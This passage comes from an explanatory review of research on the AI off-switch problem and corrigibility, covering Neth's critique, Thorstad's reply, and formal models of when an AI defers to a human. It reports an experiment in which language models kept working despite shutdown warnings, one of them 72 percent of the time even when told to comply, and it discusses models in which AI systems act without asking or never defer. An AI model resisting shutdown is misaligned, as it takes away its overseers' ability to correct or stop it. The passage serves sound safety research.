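Another reply is that AI systems might defer almost every time, which could be good enough. Neth answers that a single failure could be catastrophic if it led to an irreversible change. In an example from Russell, an AI system's plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange. Neth also sees no good reason to think failures would be rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want.

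The second answer is convincing for misleading signals but much less so for hardware faults. People plausibly misstate their preferences more than 1.2 percent of the time, whereas a working processor almost never reverses an answer.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites Neth among those who think that switching off AI systems may be harder than it looks, but argues that the leading arguments need substantial further assumptions to show that this creates an existential risk. For example, an AI system might value human welfare as well as its task, and a global catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so a system with such goals could have good reason to accept being switched off before it caused one. This is compatible with Neth's conclusion that no proof yet guarantees deference, which is a much weaker claim than that AI systems will probably resist being switched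 off when it matters most.

It is also unclear whether existing AI systems fit the model. Neth concedes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, but he assumes for the sake of argument that it makes sense to describe these systems that way. If it doesn't, the theorem he is criticising doesn't apply to them, and his objection may not either.

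Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, managed to keep working between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Telling them to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 percent or less in two of them, but only to 72 percent in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained how to comply.

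As Thorstad points out, this was a single harmless task, so it is weak evidence about dangerous situations. The off-switch game also leaves out how a request is worded, which made a large difference here. For systems like these, tests of how they respond to instructions seem more informative than a theorem about what an ideal agent would prefer.

### Strong assumptions or weak ones

Neth presents his two arguments as a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI systems will be safe. One can prove interesting guarantees from strong assumptions, such as expected utility maximisation, certainty of conditionalizing and perfect access to human preferences, but real systems may not satisfy those assumptions. Weaker assumptions cover more systems, but one can prove very little from them. He allows that some assumptions might be weak enough to cover almost all plausible systems and still strong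 enough to be useful, but says we know too little about future AI systems to tell.

Later work on the game has relaxed some assumptions and kept others. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

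| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve only when her computer runs version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant asks only about code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, because that code can do little harm. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and neither of them malfunctions. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

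In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the robot learn from a list of the human's choices, for example between risotto recipes, before deciding whether to defer. They proved that if the human sometimes chooses wrongly, a robot that is certain of her preferences will never defer. They then simulated 1,000 games, showing the robot thirty noisy choices in each. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of her preferences never deferred, while three approximate forms of Bayesian updating led to similar decisions to one another.

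This partly answers the worry about intractability, since a robot may not need exact updating to defer about as often as it should. It doesn't answer the worry about malfunction, because these robots give no credence to their updating failing.

The same researchers replied to Neth directly in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). They argue that a human has no incentive to lie to a robot that is working for her, although they expect this to change when several people and machines are involved. This argument addresses strategic lies but not noisy lines or self-deception. Neth also objects that an AI system may not update by conditionalization, and they concede that this criticism is important and "remains an open issue in AI".

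They also propose securing shutdown by giving the human's instruction strict priority over everything else. The robot ranks its options first by whether they comply with the instruction to shut down or stay on, and considers the task only to break ties. A large bonus for compliance wouldn't be enough. If the bonus were 1,000 and each task were worth 10, a robot with 101 tasks left would gain by ignoring an instruction to shut down.

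Strict priority means Rob should listen to Alice even at higher error rates, but it will still carry on after a "no" whenever a fault inverts her answer. Suppose Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice will approve the hotel and cares first about its chance of complying with her answer. If it books without listening, it has a 10 percent chance of defying her. If it listens but inverts her answer with probability d, that chance is d. It should listen as long as d is below 10 percent, compared with 1.2 percent in the original game. If Rob were 99 percent sure, the threshold would be 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent.

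Other researchers have looked for guarantees that don't depend on the robot's uncertainty about human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that the off-switch theorem applies only to an AI system that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure, and offers a method meant to work with any goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks separate safety goals above the task, much as Benavoli and colleagues do. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI learns from rewards when to ask for human oversight, and the original off-switch game is a special case. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the original result on the conditions that the AI's uncertainty is well calibrated and that it regards the human's decisions as a good enough guide to what she wants.

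All of these approaches still need some physical part of the system to work when the shutdown instruction arrives. Carey suggests designing systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module is correct, instead of relying on an entire prior or reward function being correct. Such a module could still fail, but engineers can test and duplicate it much more easily than they can check everything an AI system believes about what people want.
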